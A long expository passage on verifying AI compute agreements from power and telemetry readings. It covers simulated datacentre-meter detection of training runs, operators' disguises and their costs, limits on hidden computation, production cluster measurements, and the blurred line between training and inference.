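The probes in the last two sections read the current of one chip, but a meter on a whole building's electricity supply measures all the chips together and may take only ten or so readings a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson (who also tested the signature check), Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a verifier could still detect a large training run with such a meter. Companies keep recordings from real datacentres private, so all the study's power readings are simulated.

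### One step a second

When thousands of chips train one model, they compute at the same time and then wait while an all-reduce adds up their gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that a chip draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle power during the all-reduce. Even when developers overlap the two phases, most data-parallel runs have a significant wait at the end of every step. In extreme cases, a single datacentre's power use swings by tens of megawatts.

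The swings are this large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. Suppose each of 10,000 chips varies by 300 watts. If they are all training one model, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they are doing unrelated work, most of the variation cancels, and the total typically varies by about 300 × √10,000 watts, or 30 kilowatts. A building meter therefore shows the variation the chips share but not the detail of individual chips.

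A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A pattern that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 hertz and usually smaller ones at 2 hertz, 3 hertz and so on. In Choukse and colleagues' recording of a large training run on H100s, most of the variation in power lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz.

Inference should have no such line. Modern serving software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every decoding step, so the steps vary in length, and prompts arrive at irregular times. The power still varies, perhaps a lot, but the variation spreads over many frequencies.

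### The simulated datacentre

Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with a model that Ko and Zhu had built to study AI's effect on the electricity grid. Each run takes 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, computes for 55% to 80% of each step, and draws about 30% less power while accelerators exchange data. Choukse and colleagues say power can fall to near idle during the exchange, so the simulation may understate the signal.

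In each simulated recording of training, one large run takes 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the recordings of permitted work, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs stay. The detector therefore has to find a dominant training run while ignoring the weaker lines from the small ones.

The team built its own inference model, and nobody has checked it against measured power. They deliberately made the case difficult by simulating one large server instead of many independent ones, whose fluctuations would partly cancel. At the frequencies that matter, the simulated inference power varies more than training power but has no spectral line.

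They also let the training rhythm drift, because real runs don't keep perfect time. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested link can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. In the simulation, the step rate is f₀ × g, where f₀ is the run's usual rate and g starts at 1 and changes a little at every step:

gᵢ − 1 = 0.98 × (gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + a small random number

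The factor of 0.98 brings the rate back towards normal over roughly 50 steps. Larger random numbers make the rate drift further from normal, and Kimpson and colleagues tried random numbers with standard deviations from 0 to 1.5 hertz.

### Following a moving line

If the rhythm is steady, it shows up as a peak in the average spectrum of the whole five-minute recording. But the spectrum separates frequencies about 0.02 hertz apart, so a rate that wanders by 0.1 hertz in each direction spreads its power over about ten neighbouring frequencies, and none stands out much.

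Kimpson and colleagues instead follow the line as it moves, using a method from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They first cut the recording into 16-second frames, with a new frame starting every 8 seconds, and calculate a spectrum for each of the 36 frames. Together, the spectra form a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency. The tracker searches between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, where each frame has 23 frequency bins, each 0.0625 hertz wide.

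The tracker then divides each bin by the median bin of the same frame and takes the logarithm, which removes changes in overall power. A bin at the median scores 0, and one with five times as much power scores ln 5, or about 1.6. If a server simply becomes busier, the median rises along with the other bins, so the scores hardly change.

The tracker then looks for the path through the grid, one bin per frame, with the highest total. It subtracts one point for every bin the path moves between frames:

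V = (sum of the path's scores − number of bins moved) / number of frames

Suppose the line scores 1.6 per frame, moves up one bin and stays there. A path that follows it loses one point once and gains 1.6 in every later frame, so following raises its total score. In noise, the brightest bin jumps about at random, and a path that followed it would lose more in penalties than it gained. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the tracker avoids trying them all by using the Viterbi algorithm. For each bin in each frame, it keeps only the best path ending there, then extends those 23 paths to find the best ones for the next frame.

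Every recording, even one of pure inference, has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold for V. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91, so that 1% of simulated recordings of permitted work score above it. An inference recording they show as an example scores 0.73.

### Results without disguise

The table gives the share of undisguised training recordings that each method detected, with 200 recordings of each kind.

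| Drift of the step rate (standard deviation) | Fixed-frequency test | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 hertz | 59% | 100% |
| 0.4 hertz | 23% | 100% |

With a drift of 0.8 hertz the tracker still detected 99%, and with 1.5 hertz it detected 96%. Those drifts are extreme for a run with about one step a second, so the top rows matter most for an honest operator. In those rows, the fixed-frequency test would miss two in five runs whose speed varies by about 10%, even though the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

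Another standard test, which needs a line to stay exactly in time over the whole recording, detected at most 3% of runs at any drift. Small timing errors at each step add up, even in a run with a constant average rate.

To find out how much better a detector could do, Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark detector that uses the average spectrum of both kinds of recording, which no real verifier would have. It detected every training run, so the recordings contained enough information and the tracker's few misses come from its method. The 1% false-alarm rate is only approximate, because with 200 recordings the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores.

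### What the meter has to do

The tracker works only if the meter is fast enough. It detected nearly all training at two or more readings a second, but only 33% at one reading a second, and it did no better than chance at one every two seconds. One reading a second is too slow to capture a one-second rhythm, as it was for the chip's own counters. Averaging can also hide the rhythm. Detection fell to 32% when each reading was a one-second average, but stayed at 94% with half-second averages.

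The figure of two readings a second also assumes that the meter does not filter out fast variation. At that rate, a rhythm faster than 1 hertz appears in the readings as a false, slower one, which the tracker finds just as well. Many real meters have a filter to prevent this, and a verifier using one would need at least 3.4 readings a second.

Existing instruments are probably too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips supplied with 150 megawatts. The power supplies in its racks report a one-second running average, which Meta logs every few seconds. A verifier would have to install a faster meter, though it could still be about a million times slower than the probe Gargiulo and Kulp used.

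### Disguises and what they cost

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tested eight disguises, which disturb the timing of steps, vary the work in each, move the rhythm to another frequency, change its shape, or mix the run with other work. The tracker detected at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings of these disguises.

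Irregular timing hid at most 24% of five-minute recordings, and at that setting each token took 159% longer to train on. Varying the work per step was the only method that hid a large share. One form hid 55% of recordings from the tracker and the strongest form hid 73%, and neither slowed the chips.

A model learns less from the same amount of text when the text is spread unevenly over the updates. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. In a standard approximation, an update based on a batch of size B makes progress in proportion to B/(B + N), where N depends on how noisy the gradients are. Kimpson and colleagues measured N at about 14 in their units. An update on 64 units of text then makes about 2.3 times as much progress as one on 8 units, but takes eight times the computation.

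They measured this waste by training a small language model, with 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens. The disguise that hid 55% of recordings needed 267% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same loss. The disguise that hid 73% needed 93% more, or 81% more with tuned training settings. At 93% more, an operator would need about 116,000 chips for a run that would otherwise take 60,000.

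Nobody knows whether these overheads hold for a frontier model. The approximation gives 53% to 184% for the first form, depending on the noise in the gradients. At the measured noise level it predicted 163%, well below the 267% in the experiment. The team also searched only a limited set of schedules, so one with a lower overhead may exist.

### Watching for a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at each site. Because of this, and because a large training run lasts for weeks, Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's recordings into one decision.

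The verifier compares each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. If p is roughly the share of these that score at least as high, the window's multiplier is 1/(2√p). A typical permitted window, with p = 0.5, gets 0.7, a window that scores higher than 99% of them gets 5, and one that scores higher than all 5,000 gets about 35. The verifier multiplies these numbers together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so two consecutive windows with a multiplier of 35 are enough.

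On permitted work, the multipliers average at most 1. If the windows are independent, the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, slightly more than expected but within the range of chance.

The table gives the share of disguised runs it caught, out of 200 for each form of the disguise.

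| Time watched | Form that hides 55% of recordings | Form that hides 73% of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13% of runs. In 25 of them the product didn't grow on average, so the test would probably never flag them. Whether a run belongs to this group depends mostly on its step rate, which stays the same from one window to the next.

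The tracker uses only the evidence from the best path. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths raised detection of the stronger disguise in single recordings from 28% to 36%, but the disguise remained mostly effective.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for a real site, as it was for the earlier classifiers. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier would have to set the threshold from recordings of the site itself, made at times known to be free of training. As with the signature check, training hidden in those recordings can make the detector miss training.

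### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a steady rhythm in the site's power use, and other work can have one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that aren't training in the sense of producing a better model:

- a run that goes through the full training step and discards the update
- a run that only calculates gradients
- a non-AI program with a cycle like that of training
- an oscillation in the chips' power controllers
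- inference with requests arriving at regular intervals

They scored these with three classifiers that use the tracker's score and other features of the recording. Each classifier separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly and labelled at least 97% of recordings of all five loads as training. If two loads produce the same power readings, no classifier, however elaborate, can tell them apart from the readings alone.

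The last three loads matter most, because an honest operator might run them. Bulk inference jobs and servers that do only prefill could have a regular cycle. The power controller on a real A100 oscillates at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz when its load varies, though the oscillations of thousands of chips should mostly cancel out. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the spectral lines their instruments produce, and a verifier could do the same for each site. But an operator who knew the list could hide a training run at one of the listed frequencies.

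Very large runs raise a different problem, because their steps can be too slow for the tracker's search range. Choukse and colleagues say the power dips may come a second or less apart in some jobs and tens of seconds apart in others. Llama 3.1 405B, at 6.2 seconds a step, had a rhythm of 0.16 hertz, below the 0.3 hertz where the search starts. It might still produce weaker lines within the range, at multiples of 0.16 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier can extend the search downwards by using longer frames, but they didn't test this. They also leave out training in which the chips don't work in step.

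### How datacentres smooth their power

Datacentre operators have their own reasons to get rid of the rhythm. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that the swings wear out batteries, generators and cooling systems. One person she interviewed said that gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, developed cracks. The site has batteries to reduce the strain. In 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the US grid, issued a rare level-three alert that required large datacentres to deal with the risks they pose.

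Grid operators want to limit power oscillations at the frequencies the verifier needs. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a utility's requirements, which limit oscillations between 0.1 and 20 hertz. That band contains the tracker's whole search range.

One way to meet such a limit is to give the chips dummy calculations when their power use dips, though this wastes electricity. Choukse and colleagues built a version that slowed training by less than 5%. Ardestani and colleagues' version for Meta runs all the time but yields to real work, and it slows training by less than 3%. They report that it "completely mitigated" the training pulses in the power use of a very large cluster.

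Another way to smooth power draw is to store energy and release it when the chips need it. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks whose power supplies contain capacitors that store 65 joules per chip. The capacitors charge when power draw dips and discharge while the chips compute. In a test that trained a language model, they cut the rack's peak draw from the grid by 30% and largely removed the fluctuations. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Stanford that keeps swings within grid limits without changes to the training software, though so far only as a 10-kilowatt prototype. NVIDIA's planned 800-volt systems will combine capacitors with batteries that can supply power for longer, according to its *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*.

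A rough calculation suggests that storage already on sale could weaken the line a great deal. Flattening a cycle completely takes ΔP × ρ × (1 − ρ) × T joules of storage, where ΔP is the swing in watts, ρ the share of the step spent computing and T the length of the step in seconds. A chip in the simulation draws up to 850 watts for its work, and this drops by about 30%, or 255 watts. With ρ = 0.65 and one step a second, that makes 255 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 1 = 58 joules, which is less than Nvidia's capacitors hold. Steps of 6.2 seconds would take 360 joules, so slow cycles would still show. The calculation ignores that real capacitors can't release all their energy and that newer chips have larger swings in watts.

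Kimpson and colleagues tested only partial smoothing. When the power system removed half the swing around the step rate, detection hardly changed, but when it removed 90% or more in the middle of the search range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. They accept that storage large enough to flatten the load would leave a meter on the grid side with nothing to detect, but they didn't simulate this. A verifier could then put the meter between the storage and the chips, or measure the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

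The access a verifier needs depends on where the energy storage is. If it is a battery for the whole building, the verifier's meter can stay outside the computer halls. Nvidia's capacitors and the Stanford system are inside the racks, so the meter would have to go there too, and the method would lose much of its advantage over probes on individual chips.

Moving the meter doesn't help against dummy calculations, because they keep the chip's own power draw steady. One of the eight disguises filled the dips in a similar way, and the tracker detected every run that used it. Meta's smoothing may be more thorough than the simulated version, or its records may still contain a faint line that doesn't show up in a graph. Meta could settle this by running the tracker on its own recordings, with the smoothing on and off. Until someone does, a verifier should probably assume that the method is weaker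 at sites that smooth their power, and that such sites will become more common. That may take a while, because Malik's sources said that too few new datacentres have enough smoothing equipment, and that batteries installed for the purpose sometimes wear out within weeks.

### How much work a power reading can hide

The tracker does not show how large a run is, which a verifier needs to know if an agreement allows small runs. A site's total energy use should help, but the earlier limit on hidden training depends on the assumption that the verifier knows the energy per token.

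The companion paper *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how far that assumption can be wrong. It models a chip's power as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is everything else, such as leakage and cooling. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sits and the supply voltage, all of which the operator controls. Because the meter records only P, a chip doing many operations at a low r can produce the same reading as one doing few at a high r.

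Kimpson and colleagues measured the ranges on Nvidia A100s. Operations in 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and P₀ could vary by 41 watts. Hidden operations used the least energy in 8-bit arithmetic, at 0.51 picojoules each.

Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work that keeps the chip busy 42% of the time, about 131 trillion operations a second. An honest run could draw 144 to 287 watts, so the verifier has to accept readings up to 287 watts. If the work drew only 144 watts, 143 watts would be unaccounted for, and the uncertainty in P₀ adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second.

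The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The A100 performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the free 58% of the time has room for about 362 trillion, almost exactly the 361 trillion of the hidden work. This is the worst case, because a busier chip would have less free time and a less busy one would have less energy in which to hide work. The hidden work could thus reach 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second without showing on the meter.

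This figure is an upper limit, because it combines the most favourable value of every quantity, and a real program may not be able to achieve them all at once. To test what is possible in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of programs that used nearly the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. They hid up to 0.41 of a chip's capacity, at a level of declared work where the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too high for a power meter alone to enforce a limit on computation.

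More information brings the limit down. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The power reading, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a real language-model layer in 8-bit arithmetic | 0.071 |
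| The chip was in use throughout, so P₀ can't be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work produces the large drop in the limit only if the verifier uses the same clock speed as the operator, because the energy per operation rises with the chip's voltage, which follows its clock speed. An outside meter doesn't show the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for observing it that a verifier could use today. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock from the chip's radio emissions.

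The next row assumes that a cheat would hide only useful computation. The operations that used the least energy in the team's tests compute nothing useful, so the team measured part of a real language model running in 8 bits, which used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They measured only two arrangements of one model, and another useful program might use less energy.

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated a limit assuming that hidden work must use 16-bit arithmetic, and got 0.66 with the meter and 0.23 after rerunning. They justify the assumption by arguing that nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. That may be true of the A100, but Nvidia has since trained language models mostly in 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a verifier of newer chips couldn't rely on this argument.

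All the measurements come from A100s in one cluster, and the team read the energy from the chip's own counter, with no outside meter. The platform didn't let them control the clock speed, so the ranges may be too narrow. They also don't extend the limit to a building with many chips, where the operator could choose how to spread the declared work across them.

Even if the tightest figure, 0.059, held for each chip in a datacentre of 10,000 H100s, the operator could hide the work of 590 of them. By Shavit's estimate, 314 H100s running for a year are enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the limit in the draft treaty of 2025.

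## Measurements from running clusters, and work that mixes training with inference

Researchers made nearly all the recordings described so far to study detection, and the datacentre readings were simulated. A few other teams have measured clusters in regular operation or run standard jobs on them, mostly to plan electricity supply or find wasteful programs. Nobody was disguising the workloads in these recordings, so they show how much training and inference differ in the easiest case for a verifier.

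### Microsoft's production clusters

The most useful figures come from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) studied how many servers Microsoft could add to a fixed electricity supply. They measured the combined power of whole rows of servers every two seconds, in clusters that trained language models and in one that answered users' requests.

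| Power use in production | Training | Interactive inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, as a share of the power supplied | 97% | 79% |
| Largest change within two seconds, as a share of the power supplied | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term variations |

The difference is much harder to find in a single server. In Patel and colleagues' tests of individual eight-A100 machines, training usually reached the chips' rated power, and so did prefill. Across a row of servers, different inference services receive prompts at different times, so their prefill peaks rarely coincide and the row's total power stays fairly steady, while chips that train one model pause together. In the single-server tests, power at the end of each training step fell to 75% of the rated level for one model, 50% for another and 20% (idle power) for a third. The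 training tests used fine-tuning because the team didn't have enough chips for full training.

Kimpson and colleagues' simulated building meter was probably a harder test than a real chatbot service would be, because they deliberately made simulated inference vary more than training at the relevant frequencies, whereas Microsoft's real inference varied far less. Their tracker follows the rhythm of the steps, so it did no better than chance with one reading every two seconds. The size of the swings was still visible in Microsoft's data at that sampling rate, and a rule that flagged any change of more than 20% in two seconds would have separated these particular clusters.

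It is unclear how well such a rule would work elsewhere. The data come from one provider, which released only normalised subsets. The inference cluster served users who expected quick replies, and a cluster working through a large batch of documents might behave differently. The team ran its own tests on A100s, which are now two generations old, and the smoothing equipment that datacentres are starting to install would remove the swings. The inference figures do cover a reasonable length of time, since *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, used a six-week recording from the inference cluster.

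The Azure study also casts doubt on the counter classifiers' assumption that a cloud provider can read the counters on the chips it rents out. Patel and colleagues report that a customer's virtual machine usually takes over the GPU completely, including the driver software that gives fast access to the counters. The provider must then use a separate management interface that takes five seconds or more per reading. A 30-second window would hold at most about six readings, compared with 30 in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. The provider would need either the customer's cooperation or a classifier that works with much less data.

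### Older attempts to recognise jobs

Computing centres were trying to recognise programs from power readings before anyone proposed using such readings to verify AI agreements. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes work done between 2015 and 2017 on a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The servers had ordinary processors and ran no AI. The aim was to catch misuse of scientific computers, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine owned by the US National Science Foundation.

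Copos and Peisert measured the current supplying the whole rack 120 times a second during 50 runs of each of a dozen scientific test programs. Two programs were too short to classify. A random forest identified six of the other ten well, with F1 scores of 0.89 or higher, but it found only 3% of the samples from one program, which it often confused with two others. Copos and Peisert also added recordings together to imitate a busy rack. Accuracy fell as more jobs shared the rack, though programs that drew a lot of power remained recognisable. The classifier still identified one of them with about 93% precision and recall alongside ten others.

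That is mildly encouraging for a verifier who wants to find a large training run among smaller jobs. But the classifier could identify only programs it had already learned, and Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded users who disguise their work. They expected the need to learn programs in advance to matter little at a scientific centre, where 10 to 50 programs typically account for 60% to 80% of the work. AI datacentres may be similar, but their software changes quickly.

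The next step was to classify AI jobs on GPUs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster of Nvidia V100s, which are now several generations old. Each recording covered seven readings, such as utilization, memory use and power, over 60 seconds. The task was to identify which of 26 neural networks was running. The team's best classifier, a random forest, was right 93% of the time on recordings from the middle of a job. On recordings from the first minute, no classifier did better than about 83%, perhaps because most programs begin by loading data similarly.

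All the jobs were training jobs, so the challenge never tested training against inference. It shows that counters carry enough detail to distinguish quite similar programs, which is in one respect harder than telling training from inference. The 93% may also be too high. A job on several chips produced several recordings, more than five on average. The test would be easier if the classifier had learned from one chip's recording of a job and was then scored on another chip's recording of the same job. Tang and colleagues split the recordings 80/20 between fitting and testing, but don't say whether they kept each job's recordings together.

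Day-to-day monitoring is simpler than this research. According to *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024), staff at many of the participating computing centres still look through job data by hand to find faulty jobs. One centre has dashboards that flag jobs occupying GPU servers without using the GPUs. These centres work this way despite having full access to their own machines, so a verifier should not assume that operators already have a working classifier to hand over.

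### Power recordings of generative AI

More recent recordings come from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran standard benchmark jobs on servers with four H100s each and recorded power ten times a second. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 2 to 16 servers, trained an image generator on 1 to 16, and also measured inference with Llama-3 70B. They wanted to estimate how much electricity a whole datacentre needs, so they did not fit a classifier.

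The fine-tuning used LoRA and moved weights, gradients and optimizer state off the GPUs into the servers' main memory, both of which weaken the memory signature of training. Power still fluctuated rapidly after a three-minute start-up, in a way the team found consistent with chips that alternate between computing and exchanging data. The fluctuations also grew in proportion to the number of servers. From 2 servers to 16, the standard deviation should grow eightfold if the servers' power rises and falls together, but only about 2.8-fold if it varies independently. This is measured evidence for the effect that the simulated building meter depends on, though only on 64 chips. The standard deviation also includes the start-up and longer pauses that all the servers share, so its growth is not specific to the rhythm of training steps.

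Vercellino and colleagues chose and ran the benchmark jobs themselves, so the recordings don't show a cluster's usual mix of customers. But they have published the recordings, which most companies don't do, and other researchers could test their own detectors on them.

### Training jobs that contain inference

These recordings also show that a training job includes inference. Developers pause training at intervals to evaluate the model on data held out of training. Evaluation needs only forward passes, though an image generator needs many of them to produce a picture. In the image generator's 16-server run, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, with especially large swings during evaluation. By the laboratory's measurements, 16 idle servers would draw about 7 kilowatts, and their theoretical maximum is about 56.

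Evaluation can take up much of a short training job. In the fine-tuning runs, the number of epochs multiplied by the average time per epoch accounts for only 50% to 69% of the total running time. Start-up took about three minutes, and evaluation presumably accounts for much of the rest. This is uncertain because Vercellino and colleagues say evaluation's share fell as they added servers, while the unexplained time did not. A classifier that labelled the evaluation windows as inference would be right about those windows but would not identify the job as fine-tuning.

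Reinforcement learning raises the same problem on a much larger scale. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program or another model scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then attempts more tasks. Developers use this method heavily to train models that reason at length before they answer, so each update may require a lot of generated text.

A chip that alternates between generating answers and training on them might spend roughly 77% of its time on generation. This estimate assumes the earlier model with 7 billion weights running on an H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has faster memory. The chip generates 46 answers of 4,096 tokens at once. As the KV cache grows from nothing to 98 GB, the chip reads an average of about 63 GB, including the weights, for each round of new tokens. At 4.8 terabytes a second, an average round takes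 13 milliseconds, and all 4,096 rounds take about 54 seconds. Training on the same 46 answers at half the chip's peak speed takes about 16 seconds.

The split between generation and updates varies between runs. A model with a smaller cache generates text faster, and training on each answer several times adds to the time spent on updates. Generation takes longer if the model has to wait for code it has written to run. Serving software also rarely reaches the memory's full speed, which would lengthen generation.

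Developers can split the two tasks between chips, for example by using 800 of a cluster's 1,000 chips to generate answers and 200 to calculate the updates. A classifier that is right about every chip would label 20% of the cluster as training, although all 1,000 chips serve a single training run. It would give the same result for a cluster where 800 chips answer customers and 200 fine-tune an unrelated model.

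This division also weakens the case for making only chips that are good at inference. In this example, such chips could make up 80% of the cluster, so a developer who already had some ordinary accelerators could expand its reinforcement learning by adding them.

The generating chips differ from ordinary servers in that they keep receiving new weights. In this example a cycle takes about a minute, so each of the 800 chips would load 14 GB of new weights roughly once a minute, whereas a company that serves a finished model might replace it every few weeks. A monitor that could detect writes to the weights would flag the generating chips, but a classifier that looks for the optimizer update would not. Network records might also show the transfers. The current-based experiments give little idea of how a detector would perform here, because Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings were all of ordinary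 fine-tuning and their inference recordings seem to contain no decoding.

### Serving that contains training

Some servers also train while they answer customers. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey of serving software, describes FlexLLM, a system that handles requests and LoRA-style fine-tuning in the same iteration. This makes commercial sense because fine-tuning can use the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. On a chip running such a system, nearly every measurement window could contain both kinds of work.

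Online learning mixes training with inference more closely, because the model serving customers is also the one being updated, as in the accelerator design with mutable layers. A provider using either system could appear to train around the clock, whether it was adjusting a small add-on for one customer or building a more capable model.

Inference can also be part of developing a new model, as when a developer uses an existing model to write training text. The chips run only forward passes, as they do when the model answers customers, so no improvement in hardware signatures could distinguish the two uses. The text can also be generated months before the training run, in another building or at another company. An agreement meant to cover this work would need rules about where training data come from.

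### Window, chip, job or cluster

A verifier therefore has to decide what the detector's label applies to. The table shows the reinforcement learning example in two arrangements, assuming a perfect classifier. In the second, every chip generates for 54 seconds and then trains for 16.

| What the verifier counts | 800 chips generate, 200 train | All 1,000 chips alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of short windows that show training | 20% | about 23% |
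| Share of chips that train at any point in an hour | 20% | 100% |
| Share of arithmetic operations spent on training | 75% | 75% |
| Share of chips working for a training run | 100% | 100% |

The third row assumes that the developer trains once on every token the model generates. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, so generation needs only a quarter of the operations, although it occupies most of the chips. A treaty that ignored generation would miss a quarter of this run if it limited operations, and four-fifths of it in the first arrangement if it limited the number of chips. The draft treaty of 2025 sets its thresholds in operations, which makes the error from ignoring generation smaller, but a verifier who estimates operations from how long chips spend on training would also need to know how fast the chips were running.

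Short windows help a detector find an optimizer update, but the evaluation phases show that they are a poor basis for deciding whether a chip is training. Labelling a chip over an hour or a day handles evaluation and chips that alternate between training and generation, but it still misses chips that only generate.

The job is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is hard to tell where a job begins and ends. Vercellino and colleagues divide training into jobs in their datacentre model, each with a start, a duration and a number of servers, but say that this makes little sense for inference, where models stay loaded and wait for prompts. An outside verifier also can't rely on the operator's list of jobs if the operator may be lying.

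The method that Jiang and colleagues used on network records offers a partial answer. It groups chips that exchange data, which should put the generating chips with the ones that update the weights. The verifier could then treat the whole group as training if any part of it trains and frequently sends out new weights. Someone would still have to set the threshold for "frequently", since every company that serves a model eventually receives its weights from a training run.

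Labelling a whole cluster as training or inference works only if the operator keeps the two kinds of work apart, and the evidence on whether operators do this is mixed. In 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that datacentres hosted training and inference on the same infrastructure, but their 2024 version listed several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, with clusters used only for training. If the 1,000 chips in the example shared a site with 9,000 that served customers, only 2% of the site's chips would calculate updates. The site would look like an inference centre even though a tenth of its chips were working on a training run.

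### Whether the training share is too coarse

These difficulties support a broader objection to measuring how much of a datacentre's work is training. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that checking only the total amount of training, or its share of computation, is "not sufficient against covert AI development or deployment". His examples of rules that rival governments might agree on include reporting every AI system during training, using only approved models, and banning certain uses, such as fraud. A power reading or a counter can't show which model is running or what people use it for. The training share also doesn't show whether a model has improved, since a run that discards its updates can produce the same measurements.

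Cankaya would instead collect evidence that identifies every forward pass. He would monitor the network inside a datacentre with the hashes and random checks that he and his colleagues proposed for its outside connections. A secure facility would then rerun the selected work. In principle this covers the hard cases. Rerunning the work would reveal that the 800 chips were answering training tasks and not customers' questions. His suggested rules would also require developers to register the hashes of intermediate models and their training data, which would make it harder to hide where generated text went.

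But this system doesn't exist yet. It would need taps, secure facilities for the reruns, and guards or cameras to make sure nobody tampers with the equipment. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. He also leaves open how much hidden computation would matter, and asks readers specifically about inference and reinforcement learning.

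The argument for starting with a small set of telemetry readings is that chips already produce them, so clusters could record and share them now while researchers develop stronger methods. Even a rough division into training, inference and other work would give governments a common set of measurements to debate, and more detailed measurements could later help answer finer questions.

The strength of the objection depends on the rule. It is decisive for rules about approved models or banned uses, because the share of training can't show whether an operator followed them. It matters less for a limit on training, and least where an operator has declared that a site does no training, because any confirmed training would break the declaration and the verifier doesn't need an accurate share. Such a site could still generate answers for a training run elsewhere, but it would need to receive new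 weights regularly through its outside connections, where a tap could record them. For a model with 405 billion weights, each new version would be about 810 GB at 16 bits per weight.

Cankaya's reasoning also gives some support to a cheap first layer. He argues that a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to get past every layer of defence each time, so imperfect checks can add up to a strong deterrent. But he warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. A first layer that raised many false alarms could therefore do harm, especially without a better method to settle them.

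Another weakness of a voluntary scheme is that the operators who join are probably the ones nobody is worried about. A company might also cite its participation as a reason to refuse anything stricter. At first, the scheme would be useful mostly for research. If projects such as Apertus publish labelled recordings of large runs, the labels should show which chips were generating, evaluating or updating weights at each moment. Researchers could then measure how often today's classifiers mistake the generating part of a reinforcement learning run for ordinary serving, and whether adding network records solves the problem.

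## Whether the readings can be trusted

An operator who controls the machine may be able to send the verifier false readings. For example, the operator could save an hour of counter readings from a chatbot service, then train a model and send the saved readings in place of the real ones. Even a perfect classifier would label them as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no improvement to the classifier can solve this, and that researchers should work on protecting the readings.

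The risk of tampering is greatest when the operator owns the datacentre. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues say that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in log that would reveal this.

### Three guarantees

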